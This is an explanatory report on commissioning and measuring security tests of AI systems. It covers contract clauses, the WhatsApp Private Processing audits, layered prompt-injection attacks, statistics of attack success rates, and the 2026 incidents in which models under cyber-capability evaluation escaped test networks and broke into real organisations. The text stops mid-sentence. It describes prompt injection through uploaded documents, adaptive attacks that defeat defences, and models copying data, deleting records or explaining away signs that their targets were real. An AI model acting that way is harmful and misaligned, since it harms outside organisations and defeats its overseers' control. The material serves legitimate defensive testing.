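During the test, the firm tries the attacks identified in the threat model and records each attempt. Regular meetings, such as the weekly ones Trail of Bits held with Meta, help the client correct misunderstandings early. If the vendor updates the assistant partway through, the testers may not be able to repeat an attack that worked the day before, so each record should include the assistant's version and the time.

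A serious finding can't wait for the report. When the bank's testers discover the leak on the fourth day, they should call the agreed contact that day and send the evidence through a secure channel, with the steps to reproduce the attack and a stopgap, such as turning off uploads. This can fail for simple reasons, such as the contact being on holiday. Contracts can also conflict. Microsoft wants to hear immediately about a vulnerability in its services, while the bank's confidentiality clause may forbid the testers to tell any third party. The parties should settle this before the test, including who reports to a vendor that is not the client.

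The draft report usually has a summary for managers and a technical account of each finding, with its severity, the evidence and a suggested fix. KoreLogic also promises a prioritised plan and advice on follow-up tests. The bank then corrects factual mistakes, passes findings to its vendors and decides whether to fix each problem, postpone the fix or accept the risk. Arguments about severity are to be expected, since a "high" rating may delay the launch, and the firm needs to be able to refuse a change it thinks is wrong.

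In the retest, the firm attacks the repaired parts again and gives each finding a status. A fix is easiest to check when it is a specific code change that the testers can read. A retrained model is harder to check, because a few failed attacks are weak evidence that the problem is fixed. If the client hasn't budgeted for a retest, the firm can only report the client's claim that the problems are fixed.

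The final report goes to the client, and other people may see far less. For example, Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* offers an attestation for a five-day test in December 2023 labeled "OpenAI". It gives the scope but no details of any vulnerabilities. Such a document shows that a test happened, but not how well the product did.

### The clauses that decide what happens to findings

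Who owns a report and who may talk about it are separate matters. Trail of Bits kept the copyright in its WhatsApp report and licensed the report to Meta. Nobody may distribute any part of it without the firm's written consent, which makes it harder for a client to publish only the flattering pages. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Depending on the contract, the assessor keeps the right to use its work for research, or OpenAI licenses that right back. Both the work and the terms of the agreement count as OpenAI's confidential information.

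These assessors may publish only for non-commercial purposes such as research or education, and OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusal, although other parts of the contract might. The ban on commercial use is also awkward for a testing firm, since published findings are among its best advertisements. Another, looser excerpt exempts non-commercial publications from approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has released to the public, and it ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

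The bank needs some right to edit the report, because a draft may reveal a password or get a fact wrong. But it shouldn't be allowed to delete a finding or lower its severity rating. It is fairer to print the bank's objection beside the testers' conclusion, as Trail of Bits did for the findings that Meta had not fully resolved.

Evidence can be as sensitive as the report, because it may include working attacks and customers' data. The firm needs to keep it until the retest is done, but the bank will want it deleted soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires suppliers to apply its security rules to every system that holds OpenAI's confidential data. Companies outside the contract also keep copies. Google keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes retention of up to 30 days for some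 models. Anthropic requires data retention by default for testers in its verification programme. A testing firm may therefore be unable to delete everything on the last day of the test, even if it has promised to.

Liability clauses decide who pays if a test interrupts payments, if the firm leaks the evidence or if it misses something. Firms protect themselves firmly against liability for what they miss. In *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), NCC Group accepts no responsibility for errors, omissions or damage from the use of its WhatsApp report, and doesn't guarantee that a system is secure. The bank can ask the firm to carry insurance for accidents and data breaches, and should check whether the policy covers damage by an AI agent that the firm runs. The fee shouldn't depend on the result, and OpenAI says it never ties its assessors' pay to what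 they find.

### Two reports on WhatsApp's message summaries

Meta allowed the publication of two firms' reports on Private Processing, an AI system for WhatsApp, so readers can follow a real test from start to finish. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but a language model has to read messages to summarise them. Private Processing therefore runs the model inside sealed virtual machines on special hardware that should keep out even Meta's own engineers.

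Trail of Bits held its first call with Meta on 24 January 2025. Six consultants did the main review from 3 to 28 February, spending two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application's code. They had access to the source code and the running machines. The firm delivered a draft on 4 March and spent five engineer-days checking fixes in April and May. It delivered the final report on 26 August, seven months after the first call.

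The testers reported 28 findings and rated eight high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Before a phone sends any messages, it checks a fingerprint of the server's software. One high-severity finding was that the server loaded a settings file after the system had taken this fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the file to run their own code and copy every message, and the fingerprint would still have matched. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and restricts what each can contain.

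By the end, Meta had resolved 16 findings and partly resolved four. The eight it left unresolved were all rated low or informational. Trail of Bits' blog post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), opens with the more favorable statement that several vulnerabilities had compromised WhatsApp's privacy model and Meta had patched them all. It gives the full counts further down. Two of the partly resolved findings were high-severity. Outsiders still couldn't rebuild the server software from source code to check it, and Meta couldn't fully prove that nobody had tampered with its processors.

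Hess and colleagues report that they didn't attempt physical attacks, didn't review outside suppliers' services and firmware, and didn't fully analyse the open-source software that runs the language model. None of the 28 titles concerns prompt injection. The review mainly covered the sealed machines, so it isn't evidence of how the model responds to hostile messages.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the system, about twice as long as Trail of Bits, and reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one low-risk finding open and accepted the risk of the other four. The two firms disagreed about hardware attacks on the processors. NCC Group's Bakos Lang and colleagues considered them infeasible as long as a public log listed the identity of each device. Meta began publishing such identities, but Trail of Bits still called the problem only partly resolved, because a log can't prove that a listed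 chip is sound.

Heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two reports together to get 49 vulnerabilities. That is probably too many, even leaving aside the informational findings, because at least one weakness appears to be counted twice. Both firms found that Meta itself supplied the keys for the system that hides users' identities, which could have let Meta single people out.

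## How AI systems are attacked in a test and how results are measured

A planted invoice passes through several parts of the bank's assistant before any data leaks. The app accepts the file, and a program extracts its text. A search index picks the passages relevant to the customer's question, and the model reads them together with the bank's standing instructions. A tool then fetches the account records. Testers can attack each part separately, which helps the bank because it needs to know which part failed before choosing a fix.

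### The layers of an AI system

The table sorts the main classes of weakness by layer. Most of them appear in the testing chapter of the OWASP AI Exchange.

| Layer | Weaknesses testers look for | What counts as success | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Jailbreaks, leaks of training data, altered inputs that cause wrong classifications | The output breaks a rule that the parties wrote down before the test | Full input and output, model version, settings, number of attempts |
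| Instructions | Exposure of the system prompt, or text that overrides it | The assistant reveals a marker hidden in the prompt or breaks one of its rules | The system prompt and the whole conversation |
| Retrieved documents | Prompt injection through a document, or access to other people's files | The assistant follows the document, or the search returns a passage the user has no right to see | The document, the search results and the user's permissions |
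| Memory | Planted text that persists, or leaks between users | A later conversation goes wrong without a new attack | Memory contents before and after, and both conversations |
| Tools and plugins | Excessive permissions, missing checks on requests | A tool takes an action that the user didn't authorise | Tool logs, and the state of the account before and after |
| Interfaces | Weak logins, missing usage limits, approval screens that people click through | The tester enters another user's session, runs up costs or persuades a reviewer to approve a harmful action | Requests, responses and times |
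| Surrounding software | Ordinary bugs in file readers, libraries and servers | The tester reads a protected file or runs a harmless program | Server logs and proof of access |
| Downstream systems | Output that another program treats as a command | A browser, database or second agent executes the assistant's output | The output and the receiving system's logs |

A leaked system prompt is often a minor finding. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover such hidden context and to keep passwords out of it. The leak is serious if the prompt contains a password, or if an instruction in the prompt is the only thing that stops the assistant from opening another customer's account.

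Testers can check for that second problem without involving the model. They send requests directly to the program that controls access to account records, as if the assistant had made them. If the program returns another customer's records, the bank has no effective control at that point, however well the model behaves. The result is yes or no, so this test needs no statistics.

Document search needs two tests. In the first, the testers upload the hostile invoice through the real app and check that the search finds it. If they paste its text into the chat instead, they bypass the file reader and any filters, so they learn little about what a stranger's invoice would do. In the second, they query the search index directly with different customers' logins. The OWASP AI Exchange counts it as a failure if the index returns a passage from another customer's file, even when the model does not use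 it, because the data has already crossed the boundary between customers.

Memory attacks take longer to show up because text that the assistant stores in one conversation may change what it does days later. Testers therefore have to open a new conversation and compare it with one from a clean account. They also have to test long conversations separately, since a limit that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

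Testers should define success before they start. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition, and loose ones produce misleading results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political category, only one would clearly have led a model to break OpenAI's policy, so a model that answered the other nine would have looked dangerous without good reason.

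A good definition of the bank's leak is an invented customer's account number reaching an address outside the bank. The testers can create an account number that appears nowhere else and search outgoing messages for it. They should also record each step that leads to the leak. Suppose the system's search finds the planted invoice for half of the relevant questions, and the model follows the invoice's instructions in 4% of those cases. The whole attack then works 2% of the time, but the bank couldn't tell from that figure alone whether to repair the search, the model or the tool.

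### Checklists and what they miss

The top three risks in OWASP's 2026 ranking of ten risks for language-model applications are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving an assistant more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The other seven are supply-chain risks, poisoned data and models, runaway resource use, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the search index, and careless handling of output. OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. A separate list covers AI agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* groups that list's risks under tools, identities, supply chains and memory.

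Testers need procedures as well as these lists of risks. The AI Testing Guide, which OWASP (2025) released in November 2025, provides repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data. It covers bias and false statements as well as security, so a firm that promises to follow the guide should say which parts it will follow.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue follows the attacker's steps instead. The July release (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics, or attacker aims, such as reconnaissance, getting in and removing data. ATLAS marks the techniques under each tactic as feasible, demonstrated or realised, so a team short of time can start with the realised ones, which attackers already use. Teams can also use the catalogue to compare attacks. MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS and looked for techniques that many attacks depended on, since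 blocking one of those would stop several attacks.

Checklists go out of date quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a phase of work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and ATLAS now has monthly releases. KoreLogic still advertises tests for "model denial of service", a category that OWASP has since replaced with a broader one.

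A tick beside "prompt injection" also doesn't show how thoroughly the tester looked. One tester may have tried three stock phrases in the chat window, and another may have spent four days on uploaded files. The ranking doesn't fit every client either. Careless handling of output comes last on OWASP's list, but it was the fault Positive Security found in its own bank's chatbot. The lists also treat risks one at a time, so they can miss a combination like the one behind the invented bank's leak.

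Checklists are better for finding gaps than for proving coverage. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to report every category they did not test as a finding. The bank's board could then see, for instance, that nobody had tested the assistant's memory.

### Testing the model or the whole system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that the field has wrongly concentrated on models. Red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, but AI companies mostly use it to look for bad outputs from a model they have already built. A model can pass such a test and still be part of a system that fails, because many failures arise from the way models, users and other software interact. The paper therefore recommends that red teams examine the whole system as well as the model, through seven stages from the first idea to retirement. They should choose what to test in the model based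 on how the company will use it, and re-examine the system when they find a new weakness in the model.

The argument about interactions is sound. A model that follows planted instructions 1% of the time may be acceptable in a chatbot that gives opening hours, but unacceptable in one that can read account records. Testing the model behind Bunq's assistant might have shown that the model was open to prompt injection, but not that a stranger could reach it with a two-cent transfer. However, the paper includes no count of the failures that model tests miss, and its argument rests on military history, computer security and systems theory, so it can't show how large the problem is.

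The criticism also poorly describes what commercial testing firms offer. KoreLogic's scope includes data sources, agents, memory, tool connections and infrastructure, and it sells reviews of a system's design. Kroll treats OWASP's list as a baseline and then considers the risks to the client's own application and business. The criticism better fits AI developers, since the model is their product, and it fits the academic papers that Sinha and colleagues reviewed.

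A firm's website describes what a client could buy, but the contract may cover much less. A narrow scope can leave out the model, as it largely did in Trail of Bits' review of WhatsApp's message summaries. A client with a small budget has to choose which layers to test, and skipping the model can be as risky as testing only the model.

The paper's best criticism of commercial practice is that testing comes too late. The bank hired its testers when the assistant was nearly ready to launch. By then, it would have been expensive to reconsider whether an assistant that reads strangers' documents should have access to account records at all. A design review months earlier could have raised the question in a few meetings. But much of the seven-stage programme is work for the bank's own managers, which no two-week contract could cover. The paper acknowledges that the coordination would be difficult,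 that methods from ordinary security may not transfer to systems with unpredictable outputs, and that the necessary tools don't exist yet.

### People, software and agents

In manual testing, a person writes an attack, reads the response and decides what to try next. Automated testing ranges from replaying a fixed list of attacks to searching for new ones. In a search, software scores each attack's result and alters the most promising attacks. In agent-run testing, an AI agent also plans the work and writes the programs that carry it out.

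The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Dreadnode, which sells automated testing. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days at Crucible, the company's free practice site, where people try to extract secrets from protected language models. Each user's work on a challenge counted as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they automated at least some attempts, compared with 47.6% where they worked only by hand. The success rate was 76.9% with full automation and 63.1% with a mix of automated and manual attempts.

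It is hard to say how much of this gap automation caused. The researchers did not assign users to a method at random, and people who can write attack programs may be better at attacking. The labels also favour automation. The researchers first classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical model and two language models to sort the rest. Someone who gave up after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight, so the study partly compares users who kept trying with users who gave up.

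The comparison is also biased against automation, because people rarely bother to automate easy challenges, so a larger share of automated attempts are on hard ones. Automation still had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those had only one or two automated solutions. Automation seems to help, mainly because software keeps going when a person would stop.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared a stronger automated attacker with people. The program used a language model to propose changes to an attack, scored the results and built on the best ones, with up to 800 queries to the target. The people were more than 500 participants in an online contest with cash prizes. Both attempted the same 29 scenarios, in which they had to write a hidden instruction that would make an AI agent do something harmful. At least one person succeeded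 in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%.

A typical person doesn't necessarily beat the program. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The crowd also had an advantage because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the program had a single run. The researchers expect the program would have done much better with several restarts. Both studies used models that are now old, so current agents would probably do better.

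Nasr and colleagues found a much bigger difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. They tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Even without an added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted a standard attack template every time, but the search program succeeded in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries per successful run. A supplier's perfect results on a public test set should therefore give a bank little reassurance.

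Dreadnode has since moved on to agents. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses attacks, writes and runs the code, and gathers the results for a report. According to the paper's subtitle, this cuts the work from weeks to hours. Saving time is valuable, but it isn't evidence that the agent finds what a skilled person would. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that earlier adaptive attackers found only a narrow range of successful attacks. A high count of successful attacks can therefore be misleading, since five hundred versions of one trick amount to one finding.

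None of these studies compares a paid team with software on the same budget, though that is the choice a client faces. It makes sense for the bank to use software to run known attacks and repeat them after every update, and to have people look for ways in that depend on how its assistant works. Once a person discovers that uploaded invoices are a way in, software can try thousands of variations.

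### From attempts to a success rate

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. A success rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of attempts behind each success.

Researchers as well as salespeople make this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one success, while the second had one try. An attack that works on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests to Llama 2, an old Meta model, 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% of the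 requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% on the same model, though that study used a different grader.

A run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the upper 95% confidence bound. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, which is feasible only with software.

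All of this assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true of real attacks. Suppose the testers have ten versions of the hostile invoice. Nine never work and the tenth works 10% of the time, so the average success rate is 1%. With that same average, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts depends on how they choose versions. An attacker who picks a version at random for each attempt has a 63% chance. One who picks a single version at random and keeps repeating it has only a 10% chance, because nine of the ten versions never work. One who learns from the responses which version is promising, and concentrates on it, is almost certain to succeed.

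Real results vary at least this much. On Crucible, 1.97% of all attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. The mix of attackers matters too. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against one unprotected model, compared with 23.8% when the same model had a filter meant to block attacks. It is more plausible that the rate rose because different people took part, or because they had learned from earlier attempts, than because the filter helped them.

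The 3/*n* bound therefore applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. The bank can learn a good deal about one invoice from 300 copies of it, but very little about the next one a criminal will write. A useful report includes the rate for each attack, the number of different attacks the testers tried, and how they changed their approach after a failure.

### When the grader is wrong

Two figures describe the accuracy of an automated grader. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and specificity is the share of failures that it correctly rejects. The observed rate is then

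observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

If the observed success rate is 12% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 82 succeeded, and the grader identified 74 of them. It also counted 46 of the 918 failures as successes, so more than a third of the 120 reported successes were false.

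False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If no attack works, this grader will still report a success rate of 5%. The correction is also only as accurate as the figures used in it. If the firm measured specificity on just 100 failed attempts, the real value could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which would put the true success rate between about 1% and 11%.

Graders can also distort comparisons between products. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A firm that compares two models should therefore check the grader by hand on each one.

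Human and automated judgements can differ a lot. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which an automated tool accounted for most of the accepted attacks. Against one of the five defending models, the tool awarded points but human judges awarded none. The tool and the judges may have been looking for different kinds of failure, but a reader who saw only the total wouldn't know they had disagreed.

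An automated attacker makes the problem worse because it may learn to fool the grader instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. The bank can avoid much of the problem by checking for events instead of judging text. For example, if the invented customer's account number appears in an outgoing message, the bank doesn't need a language model to decide whether the attack worked.

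### What a retest must show

A retest should begin with the original attack, repeated often enough to detect it if it still works. If the attack worked half the time before the fix, five failures in a row are reasonable evidence of a change, since they would occur only 3% of the time if nothing had changed. If it worked 2% of the time, the testers need about 150 failures in a row. Over that many attempts, the grader from the example above will raise seven or eight false alarms even when the fix is perfect, so a person has to check each reported success.

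The testers then need to attack the fix. A vendor can easily block one invoice, for example by filtering a phrase in it, and leave the route to the account records open. Testers who know how the fix works should have at least as much time to get around it as they spent on the original attack. They should also use the same model version, permissions and settings as the live product.

A retest can show that a model has improved but is still vulnerable, as in an experiment from *IH-Challenge* (2026). The paper presents training data that teaches models which instructions should take priority. In the experiment, 127 paid workers attacked GPT-5 Mini and a version trained on this data, and could refine their attacks as they went. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the retrained version. Adding a monitor on the model's output lowered the figure to 7.1%.

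The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. A vendor could advertise either of these low rates, but the figures per task are closer to what a determined attacker would achieve. The workers also made more attempts per task against the retrained model, an average of 52 instead of 33, so the training probably helped more than the comparison per task suggests. If their attempts had been independent, the formula would predict success in about 39% of tasks before the training and 19% after it. The first prediction is close to the real result, but the second is much too high, which suggests that the remaining successes were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The bank would want to know which tasks those were, because the average improvement would not reassure it much if they included reading uploaded documents.

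Testing a fix in ordinary code takes far fewer attempts. Testers can send requests straight to the program that controls access to the account records, then look for other ways to reach those records.

Finally, the assistant has to remain useful. Nasr and colleagues found that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defence, but only 39% with a filter from Protect AI. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 90% of the time against the filter. A retest that counted only blocked attacks from a fixed list could have made the filter look like an improvement, so the testers should also upload a batch of genuine invoices and check that customers still get correct answers.

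## Testing unreleased models, and the isolation failures of 2026

Before releasing a model, an AI developer needs to know how much the model would help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Specialist laboratories measure this, usually by letting the model attack a simulated network. Between July and September 2026, four developers that had all used the same laboratory, Irregular, disclosed that models in such tests had broken into real organisations.

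### How a laboratory measures hacking ability

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The laboratory invents a scenario and hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. Anthropic began with 40 challenges in February 2025 and now also uses outside partners, whose scenarios are more varied than any it could build alone.

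A flag is easy to score because the model either retrieves it or doesn't, but the laboratory needs many runs. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its 14 August postmortem, a typical job involves at least thousands of simulations and takes 48 to 72 hours. Irregular tests the new model alongside at least one baseline model. The comparison probably matters more to the developer than the raw score, since a new model adds little danger if criminals can already use an equally good one. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a medium-sized company's database undetected.

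Developers often reduce a model's safeguards for these tests, then use the results to design safeguards for the released version. Irregular co-founder Omer Nevo says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* that the firm also helps train models to make them safer. It may therefore test a model it helped to train, which gives outsiders another reason to want details of its methods.

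In a capability test, the model does the attacking, and the developer uses the results to judge how dangerous a release might be. This differs from the service the bank buys, in which testers attack a real product to find flaws to repair. The laboratory needs nobody's permission to attack the targets because they are invented, but the test is safe only if the model can't reach anything else. If the network has a way out, a model with weakened safeguards and instructions to break into systems has access to the internet.

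### Irregular and its investors

Nevo and Dan Lahav, the chief executive, founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. They had met at debating championships, and Nevo had worked in research at Google and Lahav at IBM. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* cites PitchBook's estimate of about 35 staff, while Nevo puts the number at 50. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Nevo says the firm also works with governments.

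Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint. The round reportedly valued the company at $450 million. A year later, with the incidents in the news, Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks that was not yet final. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, published on 3 November, mentioned only the $80 million, so the higher valuation is best treated as still under negotiation.

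### Who left the network open, and who was meant to check

The models broke into real organisations' systems and, in the worst cases, copied data or deleted records. They could do this because a test environment that should have been sealed had internet access.

Irregular built that environment. Lahav told Bloomberg that the firm had not set up its isolation controls as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular had also given an invented company a name that matched a real internet domain, which made the isolation failure more dangerous. The firm normally checks for such matches but missed this one. The model's instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses. The model stayed within them in most runs, but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

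In its prompt, another part of the instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. Nevo says Irregular couldn't see the instructions used in one of Anthropic's incidents, and he attributes that incident to the combination of the two companies' set-ups. If he is right, nobody at Irregular could have compared what Claude had been told with what the network allowed. Nevo's point about the prompt is fair, but it doesn't explain why the network was open.

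It isn't clear that anyone was responsible for checking the isolation. Anthropic says that both companies could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests, or read more of the transcripts afterwards. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In these tests, its supplier controlled that configuration. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

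Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, six of which led to break-ins. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem among hundreds of steps of legitimate hacking.

### Who noticed, and who told whom

Anthropic found the problem only because it searched its old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that OpenAI's models had escaped from one of the company's own tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

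Irregular then warned its other clients. OpenAI heard on 29 July, two days after Irregular did (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed it told the relevant developers in late July.

| Developer | How it found out | When the public learned | Real organisations reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July; a fourth incident in September | At least three |
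| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | One |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | First week of August | One |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Three |

Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January. The company's first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for an outside review (Anthropic). A model had therefore reached a real target from one of Irregular's tests about six months before anyone noticed. Lahav later said the fix took place on the same day "where everything happened", which can only refer to the day someone discovered the fault.

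Irregular warned its clients quickly, but the public found out later, especially about Google's part. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public statement because its model had not damaged the companies. Google confirmed the break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. It had made sure the three companies knew and had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

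### Five accounts of the same fault

All five companies agree that the network should have been closed, but they agree less about what the models' behaviour means. OpenAI said the incident involved a misconfiguration and a basic security weakness at the real website, not a sophisticated escape. Meta said it was still investigating and would publish a full report. Google stressed that its model stopped in all three cases when it identified the companies as real. Irregular concluded that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into such a poorly protected domain.

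In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in Claude, which had believed that its targets were simulated. It had revised that view by September, after its researchers reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that Claude had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

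This makes Irregular's conclusion seem too reassuring. The firm was right that the break-ins took no unusual skill, but a developer would want to know before release that a model is willing to carry on against a real company. Neither the laboratory nor its client noticed this at the time. The finding doesn't excuse the open network, and Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated.

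Constantin draws a useful distinction. Four developers separately losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, while one faulty test environment is mainly a story about managing a supplier. On the evidence so far, the second reading explains why the incidents came in a cluster. (Her article dates them all to May, which is wrong for at least two of Anthropic's.)

### The missing total

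Irregular's postmortem doesn't give the number of incidents or of real organisations affected. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the postmortem instead uses phrases such as "a handful". Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario, and so "are not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that sharing a cause doesn't make them a single incident.

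Woodward's argument is stronger. A client deciding whether to trust its old results mainly needs to know the cause, but the affected organisations were separate victims. Irregular's description also conflicts with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Lahav gave Globes a more plausible account in September, saying that one environment serves many settings and that a single configuration error in it let models out several times.

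The number of organisations affected is hard to work out from the developers' statements. The figures in the table add up to eight, but some organisations may be counted more than once, because Irregular says that models from several clients attacked the same misnamed domain. If that domain accounts for one case at each of the four developers, the total drops to five, though Anthropic's fourth incident could raise it again. Counting machines gives a larger number, since one of Anthropic's incidents affected 15 real systems. Irregular is in the best position to produce a proper count, because each developer sees only its own runs. It has published a rate of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, but the total can't be calculated without the number of simulations.

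The firm has said little in reply. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August a spokesperson refused to say whether other clients were affected, because the investigation was continuing. Irregular had already told Google by then. A week later, it did not answer The Record's questions about the postmortem. Client confidentiality may explain some of this silence, and Irregular wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" before publishing the postmortem. But Google's confirmation came five weeks after the postmortem, so readers would have wrongly assumed that every affected client had already come forward.

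Other criticisms vary in quality. Woodward noted that the postmortem attributes the name clash to human oversight, the domain's obscurity and, by implication, new domains appearing after the test was designed. He argued that rechecking names would directly address only the last of these. That is a little harsh, because a second check can also catch a mistake in the first. The Record wrongly reported that Irregular didn't say whether affected third parties had been notified. Irregular says twice in the postmortem that they had been. The Record was right that Irregular gave no dates for the planned remedies, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also noted that the company gave few details about the repairs.

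Nevo says Irregular lost no clients over the isolation failures and that its clients now want it to lead joint research on safer testing. They may be satisfied with its explanation or have few other laboratories to turn to.

### Two incidents with different causes

Some press coverage mixed up Irregular's incidents with two others. In one of these, an internal OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search, models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The Irish Times wrongly connects this breach to Irregular. OpenAI says it is separate from Irregular's incidents.

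In a test that began on 25 July, some AI agents run by the British government's AI Security Institute acted against real people outside the exercise. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its instructions named the permitted targets but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI reported 19 events in total, two of which involved its own model.

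A correct network setting would have prevented Irregular's incidents. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke through the barrier, or the AI Security Institute's agents, which had no barrier. The institute's own monitoring caught its problem in three days, while Irregular's went unnoticed for months. The institute paused its riskiest tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of them around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

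### A record for every run, and a right to be told later

An opinion column in SC Media identifies a gap in ordinary testing contracts, which are written as if the test environment works the way both sides believe it does. A client can agree on a sensible scope and still have its test run in a faulty environment. If the firm discovers the fault three months later, during another client's test, the contract may not require it to tell anybody else.

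The column proposes three additions:

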